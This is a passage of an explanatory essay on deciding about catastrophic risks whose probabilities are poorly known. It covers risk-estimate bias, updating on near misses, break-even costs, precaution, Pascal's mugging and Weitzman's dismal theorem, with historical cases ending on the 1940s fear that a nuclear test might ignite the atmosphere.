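If threats differ in probability by a factor of 100 instead of 10, the correction to the mean almost disappears, because some threats would then be very dangerous. A threat estimated at 1 in 100 might be one of them.

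The correction therefore depends on how common dangerous threats are, and history provides little evidence about that. If people had feared a hundred technologies and each had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. The prior is also a judgment, even though the calculation treats it as background knowledge.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulates the whole process of ranking threats. An imaginary researcher examines 100 threats. Their real probabilities start at one in ten million and follow a power law, so that threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The researcher's errors have a standard deviation of two powers of ten, which titotal chose from the spread of answers in expert surveys. In a typical run, the threat at the top of the list seems to have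 about a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity but really has about one in a million. The median exaggeration is a factor of 60,000.

It falls to about 1,000 if the researcher looks at only 10 threats, and each extra power of ten in the errors multiplies it by about 100. titotal also mixed 50 threats whose errors had a standard deviation of one power of ten with 50 more speculative threats whose errors had a standard deviation of two powers of ten. The top threat from the more speculative group looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat from the other group, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. If AI estimates are much less reliable than nuclear ones, this kind of error could account for the whole difference.

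titotal says openly that the power law is the weakest assumption. Many natural hazards follow one, such as earthquakes and floods, but that is a pattern among events of one kind, and the simulation needs a pattern among different threats. One commenter objected that the real risks in the simulation spanned only about two powers of ten and the errors about eight, which was enough to produce the result. titotal reran it with more varied risks and smaller errors, and the top estimate was still typically more than 100 times too high.

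These factors are also medians. On titotal's original assumptions, a threat that the researcher rates at 1 per cent has a median real probability of about 1 in 3 million, but the mean is about 1 in 85,000, because a few such threats are as bad as they look. Expected loss depends on the mean, so for that calculation the estimate is too high by a factor of about 850. This is still a very large error, but it is much smaller than the factor of about 30,000 calculated from the median.

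The simulation also assumes that nobody learns more about the threat at the top of the list. Another commenter argued that many people had come to worry about AI independently, often before anyone ranked it, and that evidence from real systems has accumulated since. titotal answers that people in the field influence one another and may share the same mistake. Averaging their estimates would remove most of the problem if their errors were independent, but it does not remove errors they share. The correction is therefore most convincing for a threat that a few people have picked from a long list and hardly studied. For AI, it is a good reason to distrust a figure that rests on one group's intuition, but it does not provide a better figure.

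### Learning from crises that ended well

People should update an estimate as evidence arrives. In the earlier example of crises that might lead to nuclear war, an analyst might give each crisis a 5 per cent chance of escalating. To update this figure, the analyst also has to say how firmly they hold it. One common way is to use a beta distribution, which has two numbers that work like counts of past cases. An analyst who chooses Beta(1, 19) reasons as if they had seen one crisis that escalated and 19 that did not. After ten more crises without escalation, the distribution is Beta(1, 29) and the estimate is 1 in 30, or 3.3 per cent.

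So ten peaceful endings in a row would lower the estimate by only a third, and at three crises in 60 years, they would take 200 years to happen. The result also depends heavily on how confident the analyst is in the starting estimate. Beta(10, 190) and Beta(0.1, 1.9) both start at 5 per cent, but after the same ten endings the first would fall only to 4.8 per cent and the second to 0.8 per cent, a nearly sixfold difference.

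Counting every peaceful crisis alike also discards information. The Cuban missile crisis counts as peaceful despite the reported near launch of a Soviet nuclear torpedo. An analyst can include near misses by splitting escalation into two steps, a near miss and then war. Suppose the analyst starts with a 25 per cent chance that a crisis produces a near miss, from Beta(1, 3), and a 20 per cent chance that a near miss leads to war, from Beta(1, 4). Multiplying these gives the same 5 per cent chance that a crisis leads to war.

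| Near misses in ten peaceful crises | Chance of a near miss in the next crisis | Chance that a near miss leads to war | Chance of war in the next crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Three | 29% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Six | 50% | 9% | 4.5% |

Each near miss is evidence that people can stop at the last moment, but also that they often come that close to disaster. Ten crises without a near miss would be very reassuring, but they would be hardly reassuring at all if six had been near misses. People can easily notice only the good news, as NASA officials did when they treated partly eroded O-rings as proof of a safety margin.

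### Saying in advance what would change the estimate

Other people's opinions are evidence too. Carlsmith reasons that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less so. He says he moved somewhat towards their numbers, but not far, because he found few of their written arguments persuasive. How far he should have moved depends partly on how surprising their numbers were, and he admits he had not explicitly forecast whether they would be lower than his. A change in someone's estimate is easier to judge if they say in advance how much each possible result would change their mind.

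Forecasters can improve a rough estimate with conditional forecasts. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance per year of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The institute also asked what the chance would be if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The median answer was 1.5 per cent.

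The experts typically expected AI to reach that level around 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio compared a leading AI model with teams of virologists, they found that it had already reached that level by the spring of 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the yearly risk was therefore five times what they had thought. They had also said the risk would fall back to about 0.4 per cent if AI companies put strong safeguards on their models and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders and customers.

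The institute had asked separately when AI would pass the test and what would follow, so the result showed that the experts were wrong about the timing but didn't settle what would follow. The 1.5 per cent is still a judgement, and AI might have passed early because the test was easier than the experts had assumed. An expert could reasonably choose not to move all the way to 1.5 per cent on those grounds, but would have to explain what the test had failed to measure.

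## When should a risk be acted on if its probability is only roughly known?

If the biology experts' reasoning was right, progress in AI had raised the yearly risk of a large accidental or deliberate epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. This fivefold increase doesn't necessarily justify a change of plans, because a precaution worth taking at 0.3 per cent is still worth taking at 1.5, and one worth taking only above 10 per cent still isn't.

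### The break-even probability

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and that its probability is p if nobody takes a certain precaution. The expected loss is then pL. A precaution that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk saves prL on average, so it is worth buying if prL is more than C. The probability at which the two are equal is the break-even probability:

p* = C / (rL)

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and removes 10 per cent of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The programme breaks even if the probability of the loss is $10 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 1 in 1,000.

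A more precise estimate of p can change the decision only if the credible range includes p*. This programme is worth paying for if p is known only to lie between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10, and not if p is known only to lie between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Neither decision requires a better estimate, even though the first range spans a factor of 20 and the second a factor of 10,000. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the decision depends on how likely each part of it is. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 1 in 470, and the programme is worth its cost.

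Precision can matter a great deal, as in the dispute over laboratory-made influenza. Suppose a safeguard costs a laboratory $1 million a year and halves its chance of starting a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage. The safeguard breaks even if that chance would otherwise be 1 in 5 million a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate was 500 times higher than this, and Fouchier's estimate was more than 6,000 times lower. With Klotz's later estimate of about 1 in 5.6 million, the safeguard's expected benefit would roughly equal its cost.

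The formula uses the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, which can be hard to define. A commenter under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of an impact would be close to zero, but only because people would deflect it, so they would still need to prepare. The commenter thinks a probability without precautions can't be defined for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, r, is often just as uncertain. If the $10 billion programme removes only 1 per cent of the risk, its break-even probability rises to 1 in 100.

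The size of the loss can matter more than the probability. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of human life by spending $250 billion on defences against biological catastrophe. They assumed that this would remove 1 per cent of the risk and that, barring extinction, the population would be ten billion for a million years. Using three methods, they estimated the risk of extinction at between about 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50 per century, which gave a cost of between $1,600 and 13 cents per year of life. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so the spending looked worthwhile even at the lowest probability.

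*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) keeps these probabilities but changes the estimated loss. Preventing a biological extinction saves fewer years of life if something else is likely to end humanity soon afterwards. If the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, which is close to several published estimates, the cost rises to between $50 and $625,000 per year of life. If the spending also reduces the risk only in this century, and not in every later one, the upper figure is $3.1 million. These changes put the amount governments will pay for a year of life inside the range, so the decision does depend on whether the biological risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 600,000.

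When humanity faces several large threats, the break-even point for acting on one also depends on the others, because humanity has to survive them all and the chances of survival multiply. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 per cent chance to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent, while doubling the 40 per cent chance to 80 per cent gives only 3.2 per cent. In their experiments, with 2,072 participants in total, people devoted too few resources to the threats they were least likely to survive. The interaction between threats is negligible for most of the risks that scientists try to estimate, since a 1 per cent risk from another source changes the value of a precaution by only 1 per cent.

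### When is it worth finding out more?

Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If it is 1 in 100, the $10 billion programme saves $100 billion on average, for a net gain of $90 billion. If it is 1 in 10,000, the programme saves only $1 billion, for a net loss of $9 billion. A government that goes ahead without knowing which is true gains $40.5 billion on average. A study that revealed the true probability would let it avoid the $9 billion loss half the time, so the study is worth $4.5 billion.

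But a study takes time. Suppose the threat lasts for ten years, with the risk spread evenly over them, and the study takes one year. If the probability is 1 in 100, waiting gives up $10 billion of protection, a tenth of what the programme provides. There is an even chance that the probability is 1 in 100, so the delay costs $5 billion on average, which is more than the study is worth. The government should start the programme at once, even if the study is free.

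The answer changes if the government would not act without a study. Suppose there is only a 5 per cent chance that the true probability is 1 in 100. The mean is then about 1 in 1,700, which is below the break-even probability, so the government would do nothing by default and waiting a year for the study loses no protection. The study has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the higher probability, in which case acting would be worth $80 billion even after the delay, so the study is worth up to $4 billion.

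A study that could not move the estimate across the threshold p* has no value for this decision, even if it is scientifically interesting. Observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 were excellent value because they cost little and were likely to settle whether it would hit Earth. Research on the risk from AI may be much worse value by this standard, since answering even the most decisive questions forecasters could find would do little to narrow their disagreement. A government can also start a programme while studying the risk, provided it can stop the programme later.

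### Options that are good enough

Engineers and policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people can't say, or can't agree on, how likely each possible value of a probability is. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making for such cases. They recommend looking for an option that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes a similar rule called robust satisficing, in which people decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

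Suppose a government faces a possible loss of $100 trillion and can do nothing, spend $20 billion to remove half the risk, or spend $500 billion to remove 90 per cent of it. The cost of each option is the spending plus the remaining expected loss. The table shows each option's regret, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest option.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Do nothing | Spend $20 billion | Spend $500 billion |
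|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | $20 billion | $499 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 billion | 0 | $440 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $480 billion | 0 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $8,500 billion | $3,520 billion | 0 |

If the government can accept a regret of up to $100 billion, the $20 billion programme stays within that limit in three of the four rows, while the other options do so in only two. A robust satisficer would therefore choose the $20 billion programme. Someone who gave the four probabilities equal weight and minimised the expected cost would choose the $500 billion programme, because of the bottom row.

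Real applications use many more futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study in which Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax, subsidies for new technology, and a combination of the two as ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. A computer searched for plausible combinations of economic and climate assumptions and kept 1,611 of them. The analysts then looked for the conditions under which each policy had low regret. The tax and subsidies together did better than the tax alone if, for example, energy users differed in their preferences and could learn about a new technology by adopting it.

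The best argument for robust choice is that a policy can be ideal if somebody's best guess is right but disastrous at other probabilities that the evidence also allows. If the evidence is consistent with both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, it seems unwise to rely on only one of them. The philosopher John Broome thinks governments should still make their best guess and minimise expected loss.

Mogensen and Thorstad mainly worry that robust choice reintroduces the probabilities it was meant to avoid. For example, if we add rows for 2, 3 and 5 per cent to the table, the $500 billion programme is good enough in five of the seven rows and the $20 billion programme in only three. Counting rows gives each the same weight, so whoever chooses the rows in effect chooses how likely high probabilities are. Savage long ago made the more general objection that anyone who assigns weights to several possible probabilities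 can average them into a single one.

A defender can answer that no row gives the one correct probability, so a weight on a row is not the chance that the row is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this answer is. The answer fails if the rows describe possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one future will happen.

It is also unclear why anyone should settle for a good-enough option. One possible reason comes from Mogensen and Thorstad's comparison of the possible probabilities to voters. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone. If somebody proposes a second, nearly identical combination, the 60 per cent may split evenly between the two, and the tax wins with 40 per cent. This can't happen if people vote for every option they find acceptable. Similarly, counting the probabilities at which each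 option is good enough prevents two similar precautions from taking support from each other. The weakness is that somebody has to decide what is good enough. If the acceptable regret in the table is $500 billion, the most expensive programme passes in every row.

Lempert and his colleagues say that their method is meant to show decision-makers the main trade-offs, not to determine the best strategy. It shows the trade-offs well. The table makes clear that the choice between the two programmes depends on whether to take probabilities of several per cent seriously. The larger programme costs an extra $480 billion and removes a further 40 per cent of the risk, so the break-even probability between them is 1.2 per cent.

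### Precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle give more weight to bad outcomes. In its strongest form, the principle requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do much harm, and anyone who creates a possible risk has to prove that the activity is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that this version is paralysing because, in the cases that matter, every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market until trials have ruled out every possible harm protects some patients but leaves others untreated. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that the principle might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

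According to *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024), in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more limited version, which he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle after the political philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if they lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain by taking the risk, and would face an unacceptable outcome if it went wrong. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic.

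These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection, because they exclude cases where taking the precaution would mean losing something important. But they also exclude many of the hardest cases. Fouchier thought his influenza research could help prevent a pandemic, so he would have denied that the world had little to gain from it. The principle could not have settled his argument with Lipsitch and Inglesby until they agreed on how useful the research was.

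Choosing by the worst outcome also gives odd advice if no precaution removes the whole risk. In the example above, the catastrophe could still happen after the government had spent $500 billion, making the total loss $100.5 trillion instead of $100 trillion, so the rule, taken literally, favours doing nothing. It makes more sense to prepare for the highest credible probability, which in the table is 1 in 10. That favours the $500 billion programme, but the recommendation depends on who decides that 1 in 10 is credible and 1 in 5 is not.

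Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic raises the same difficulty. Hopster reports wide agreement that precaution is for realistic threats, not far-fetched ones, and recommends it when cost–benefit analysis gives no answer. But calling a threat far-fetched is a rough judgement that its probability is very low, so a precautionary rule designed to work without probabilities still needs a rough probability judgement to decide which threats it covers.

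Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an intermediate rule, the α-precautionary principle, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. He thinks it calls for great caution about climate change and less about nanotechnology. In the table's example, the larger programme is better under this rule if the worst case gets more than 12 per cent of the weight. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules consider only the two extreme cases and ignore the moderate ones in between.

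*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may be pessimistic because they don't know the probabilities, or they may think that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. A good probability estimate gives people a reason to stop being cautious only if they were cautious because they didn't know the probabilities. For them, part of the value of a study is that it would make some precautions unnecessary.

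### Keeping options open

The case for precaution is stronger when a harm is irreversible and people expect to learn more about the risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits is then biased in favour of irreversible acts, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information.

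Suppose a company wants to release a modified organism that nobody could recall. It has a 99 per cent chance of being harmless and bringing $10 billion of benefits, and a 1 per cent chance of doing $800 billion of damage. Releasing it now is worth $1.9 billion on average, which is better than never releasing it. But suppose a year of trials would show whether the organism is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefits to $9 billion. Waiting is then worth $8.9 billion on average, $7 billion more than releasing it now, because the company keeps the option of cancelling the release if the organism proves harmful.

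If the company could recall the organism after a year, and the total damage in the bad case were only $10 billion, releasing it at once would be worth $9.8 billion. The company would then do better to release it and learn from the result. The probability of harm is 1 per cent in both versions, but the right decision differs because a mistake is permanent only in the first.

This reasoning has two limits. Waiting has no option value if people will learn nothing in the meantime, which may be true of risks that researchers can't test on a small scale. Precautions can also be irreversible. Sunstein points out that some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to reduce emissions before the evidence is complete. But a country that replaces its power stations early can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. Delaying a new treatment can also cause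 irreversible harm, because patients may die while waiting for it. The argument favours whichever choice leaves the better options open, which may not be the one people call cautious.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Minimizing expected loss can lead to absurd decisions when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do this is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, which is more than the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

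Yudkowsky, who had named the problem two years earlier, argued that scepticism alone might not solve it. *Pascal's Mugging* explains that a short mathematical expression can stand for an unimaginably large number. A mugger can therefore promise much more without making the story much more complicated, so the reward may grow faster than a reasonable person's probability shrinks.

Pascal resists at first. He puts the chance that the mugger will return ten times the money at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that he will return 2,000 times the money much lower. If Pascal had kept lowering the probability at least in proportion to the reward, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him. This is similar to shrinking an extravagant estimate towards the typical result. Pascal could also have put a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. In a sequel to the dialogue, *Planning for Pascal's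 Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations.

Some philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, would ignore probabilities below some threshold. This matches how people behave, since nobody plans for every one-in-a-trillion accident. But the threshold is arbitrary, and the result can depend on how people divide up a risk. Suppose a regulator ignores anything below one in a million a year, and each of 1,000 laboratories has a yearly chance of one in two million of causing a disaster. The regulator would ignore every laboratory, even though the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1 in 2,000 a year. A threshold therefore has to apply to the total risk from a policy, which requires deciding what belongs to the same policy.

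Few technological risks are as far-fetched as the mugger's promise, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme outcomes could also dominate an ordinary calculation. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme.

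Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each possible loss adds another $10 billion to the expected loss, which therefore grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the additions would be $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, and the expected loss would be just above $11 billion. An analyst could then ignore the most extreme losses without much error.

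Weitzman showed that limited data tend to produce fat tails. If an analyst knows the spread of a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from six observations, the t distribution applies instead, and the chance rises to about 1 in 500. Weitzman combined this result with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In the usual formulas, its value rises without limit as people lose everything, so multiplying that value by the probability of ruin and adding up the results can give an infinite total.

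Weitzman's main example was the climate. He used 22 studies to estimate a 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. After adding a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soil and warming seas, he put the chances at 5 per cent for more than 10°C and 1 per cent for more than 20°C, within about two centuries. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

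Nobody, including Weitzman, thinks society should spend an infinite amount on the climate. Putting a limit on the possible loss removes the infinity, but he argued that the answer then depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set. He also thought it arbitrary to treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero. He called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and thought it favoured more caution about emissions, but admitted he did not know how much more.

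William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the infinite expected harm comes from special assumptions about both the tail and the value of money. For example, suppose a society's consumption is c, the probability of very low values is proportional to cᵏ, and their harm is proportional to 1/c^(α−1), where α measures aversion to loss. The expected harm is finite only if k + 2 is greater than α. It is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, even though the tail is fat, but infinite when k is 1 and α is 3.5.

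Nordhaus also thought the usual formula for the value of money was unrealistic when people have almost none. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact. With a finite loss, the break-even formula gives a minimum probability that justifies paying. If the asteroid would kill all 8 billion people and we value each life at $10 million, the loss is $80,000 trillion, so paying $10 trillion to prevent it is worthwhile only if the chance of an impact is above 1 in 8,000.

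Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found tails too thin to produce Weitzman's result. This evidence is limited, because a collapse bad enough to end economic record-keeping would probably not be in the data. His best point is that the theorem doesn't include policies. A fat tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, they would be irrelevant to the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss. The tail is relevant to climate policy because lower emissions make extreme warming less likely.

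Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that there is no universal rule for when to use cost–benefit analysis. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, thinks that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities to include. Both accepted that nobody knew the probability of a climate catastrophe. Weitzman thought this was a reason to include the possibility, while Nordhaus preferred to work with the best current estimates and revise the policy as evidence arrived. Dethier's reading seems right, and Weitzman (2011) himself wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technical details. Nordhaus's approach is reasonable if warning signs will appear in time to change course, but much riskier if the first clear evidence of a danger is the catastrophe itself.

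### Who has to prove what?

When the credible range includes the break-even probability, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. Weitzman placed it on economists who leave extreme outcomes out of their models, though Nordhaus thought the assumptions of Weitzman's theorem were too strong to justify this. The strong precautionary principle places it on people who create a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict a technology, and think justification matters most when the policy is costly.

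Their proposal that AI policies should help even if the risk is negligible is a demanding test. Let B be the benefits a policy brings whether or not the danger is real. The policy is worthwhile if B + prL is more than C, so if p is close to zero, B alone has to exceed C. A disease surveillance system could pass because it would also detect ordinary outbreaks, but a policy that serves purely as insurance cannot. Fire insurance fails the test, and so does the $20 billion programme in the earlier table, although its expected benefits exceed its cost at any probability above 1 in 2,500.

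Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that insurers know how often houses burn, while nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from AI. That is a good reason to distrust a precise premium but a weaker reason to buy no insurance, because declining to insure against a risk when its probability is unknown in effect treats that probability as zero.

One of their readers proposed the opposite test, whether a policy also helps if the risk is high, which can give a different result. For example, encouraging companies to release their AI models openly might do a lot of good if the risk is negligible and great harm if it is high. A policy that helps in both cases is an easy choice, and people can support it without agreeing on a probability. If a policy passes only one test, someone still has to weigh the harm of wrongly adopting it against the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The same tests should apply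 to leaving a technology alone, which is also a policy.

The burden of proof should probably depend on the measure rather than always fall on the same side. The next table gives invented figures for three measures against a possible loss of $100 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and accident reports | $100 million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
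| A safety programme | $10 billion | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| A lasting ban | $5 trillion | 90% | 1 in 18 |

Someone who puts the risk between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 should support the monitoring and the safety programme but not the ban. If the monitoring proves useless, a government can stop paying for it after a year, having lost at most $100 million, and may have learned something about the risk. A government can also repeal an unnecessary ban, but it can't recover the benefits people went without in the meantime. A rough estimate can therefore be enough to justify monitoring even when it is far too rough to justify a ban.

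If the possible loss is human extinction, the break-even probability of the ban falls from 1 in 18 to about 1 in 14,000, at $10 million a life. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development, and that nobody should make such a decision on numbers without a sound basis. A supporter of the ban could answer that it would still be justified unless the 1 per cent estimate were more than a hundred times too high. Errors of that size are plausible for speculative risks, so the supporter needs evidence that this estimate is better than most.

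Inexpensive measures can do too little or last too long. If monitoring removes 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, a 9.9 per cent risk remains, and a government that starts small may not have time to do more. A measure that is reversible in principle may also be hard to end, as influenza researchers found when their 60-day pause lasted a year. A government can reduce both problems by deciding in advance what evidence would lead it to strengthen the measure, and by setting a date on which the measure ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

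## How were decisions made about nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria?

Scientists have sometimes had to decide whether to stop their work because of a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody could reliably estimate. In 1942 physicists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared the resulting bacteria might cause disease. In December 2024 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms.

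| | Igniting the atmosphere | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could calculate | How fast hot air gains and loses energy | How many weakened bacteria survive outside a laboratory | Very little |
| Who judged | A few physicists on a secret project | Mostly molecular biologists, then a government agency | Scientists from several fields, then public meetings |
| What they decided | To go ahead | To pause, then go ahead under graded rules | To ask that nobody create them |
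| What people learned later | Nitrogen fuses less readily than the physicists had assumed | The usual laboratory strain spreads poorly | Nobody has made one |

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller, who was already thinking about fusion bombs, asked whether the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, and so on around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on the reactions that power stars, checked the idea. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" and thought that he had soon convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer.

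Emil Konopinski later did a fuller calculation at Los Alamos. The best-known written version is report LA-602, which he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. In October 1945, Teller had told Fermi that the risk was greater at that test than it would be with later bombs, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. In one version of the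 calculation, they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart.

The heated air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they escape, carrying the energy away. The physicists called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

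The danger was smaller than the 60 per cent margin suggests, because no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei from the reaction would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a fireball with a smaller radius. A ball of air with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, their average energy is 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heating the ball would therefore take the energy of about 1,200 tonnes of bomb material, or 120,000 tonnes if, as the physicists thought, at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy could heat the air this way. The bomb in the first test contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

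In a much larger fireball, X-rays would also gain energy by colliding with hot electrons on their way out, so the air would cool even faster. The physicists calculated the safety factor of 1.6 after deliberately overstating the danger, and for a temperature they had no means of reaching. It is therefore much more reassuring than the factor of three that NASA officials claimed for the Shuttle's eroded O-rings.

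However, they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Bethe (1946) had given the public a simpler argument that March. The air or water around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Stars contain the same elements, yet even their most important reactions take millions of years to use up the fuel. A small fireball also cools quickly, while a star stays hot because its radiation escapes slowly. Bethe considered existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", but he admitted that physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory. He wanted a new analysis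 before the test of any improved bomb.

Later work removed most of the remaining doubt. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure these reactions, without telling the experimenters what the data were for. The measurements showed that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

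In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the analysis on a computer. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times the largest bomb ever tested, in air whose nitrogen was far more reactive than measurements allowed. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. A simulated sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, did not burn either. In 1979 two Livermore physicists calculated that igniting the ocean would take about 20 times as much deuterium as it contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

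### Three in a million

Many accounts say that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at just under three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

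There are several reasons to doubt this. LA-602 contains no probability, and nobody has produced a calculation that gives one. Bethe said that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much he said to her. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

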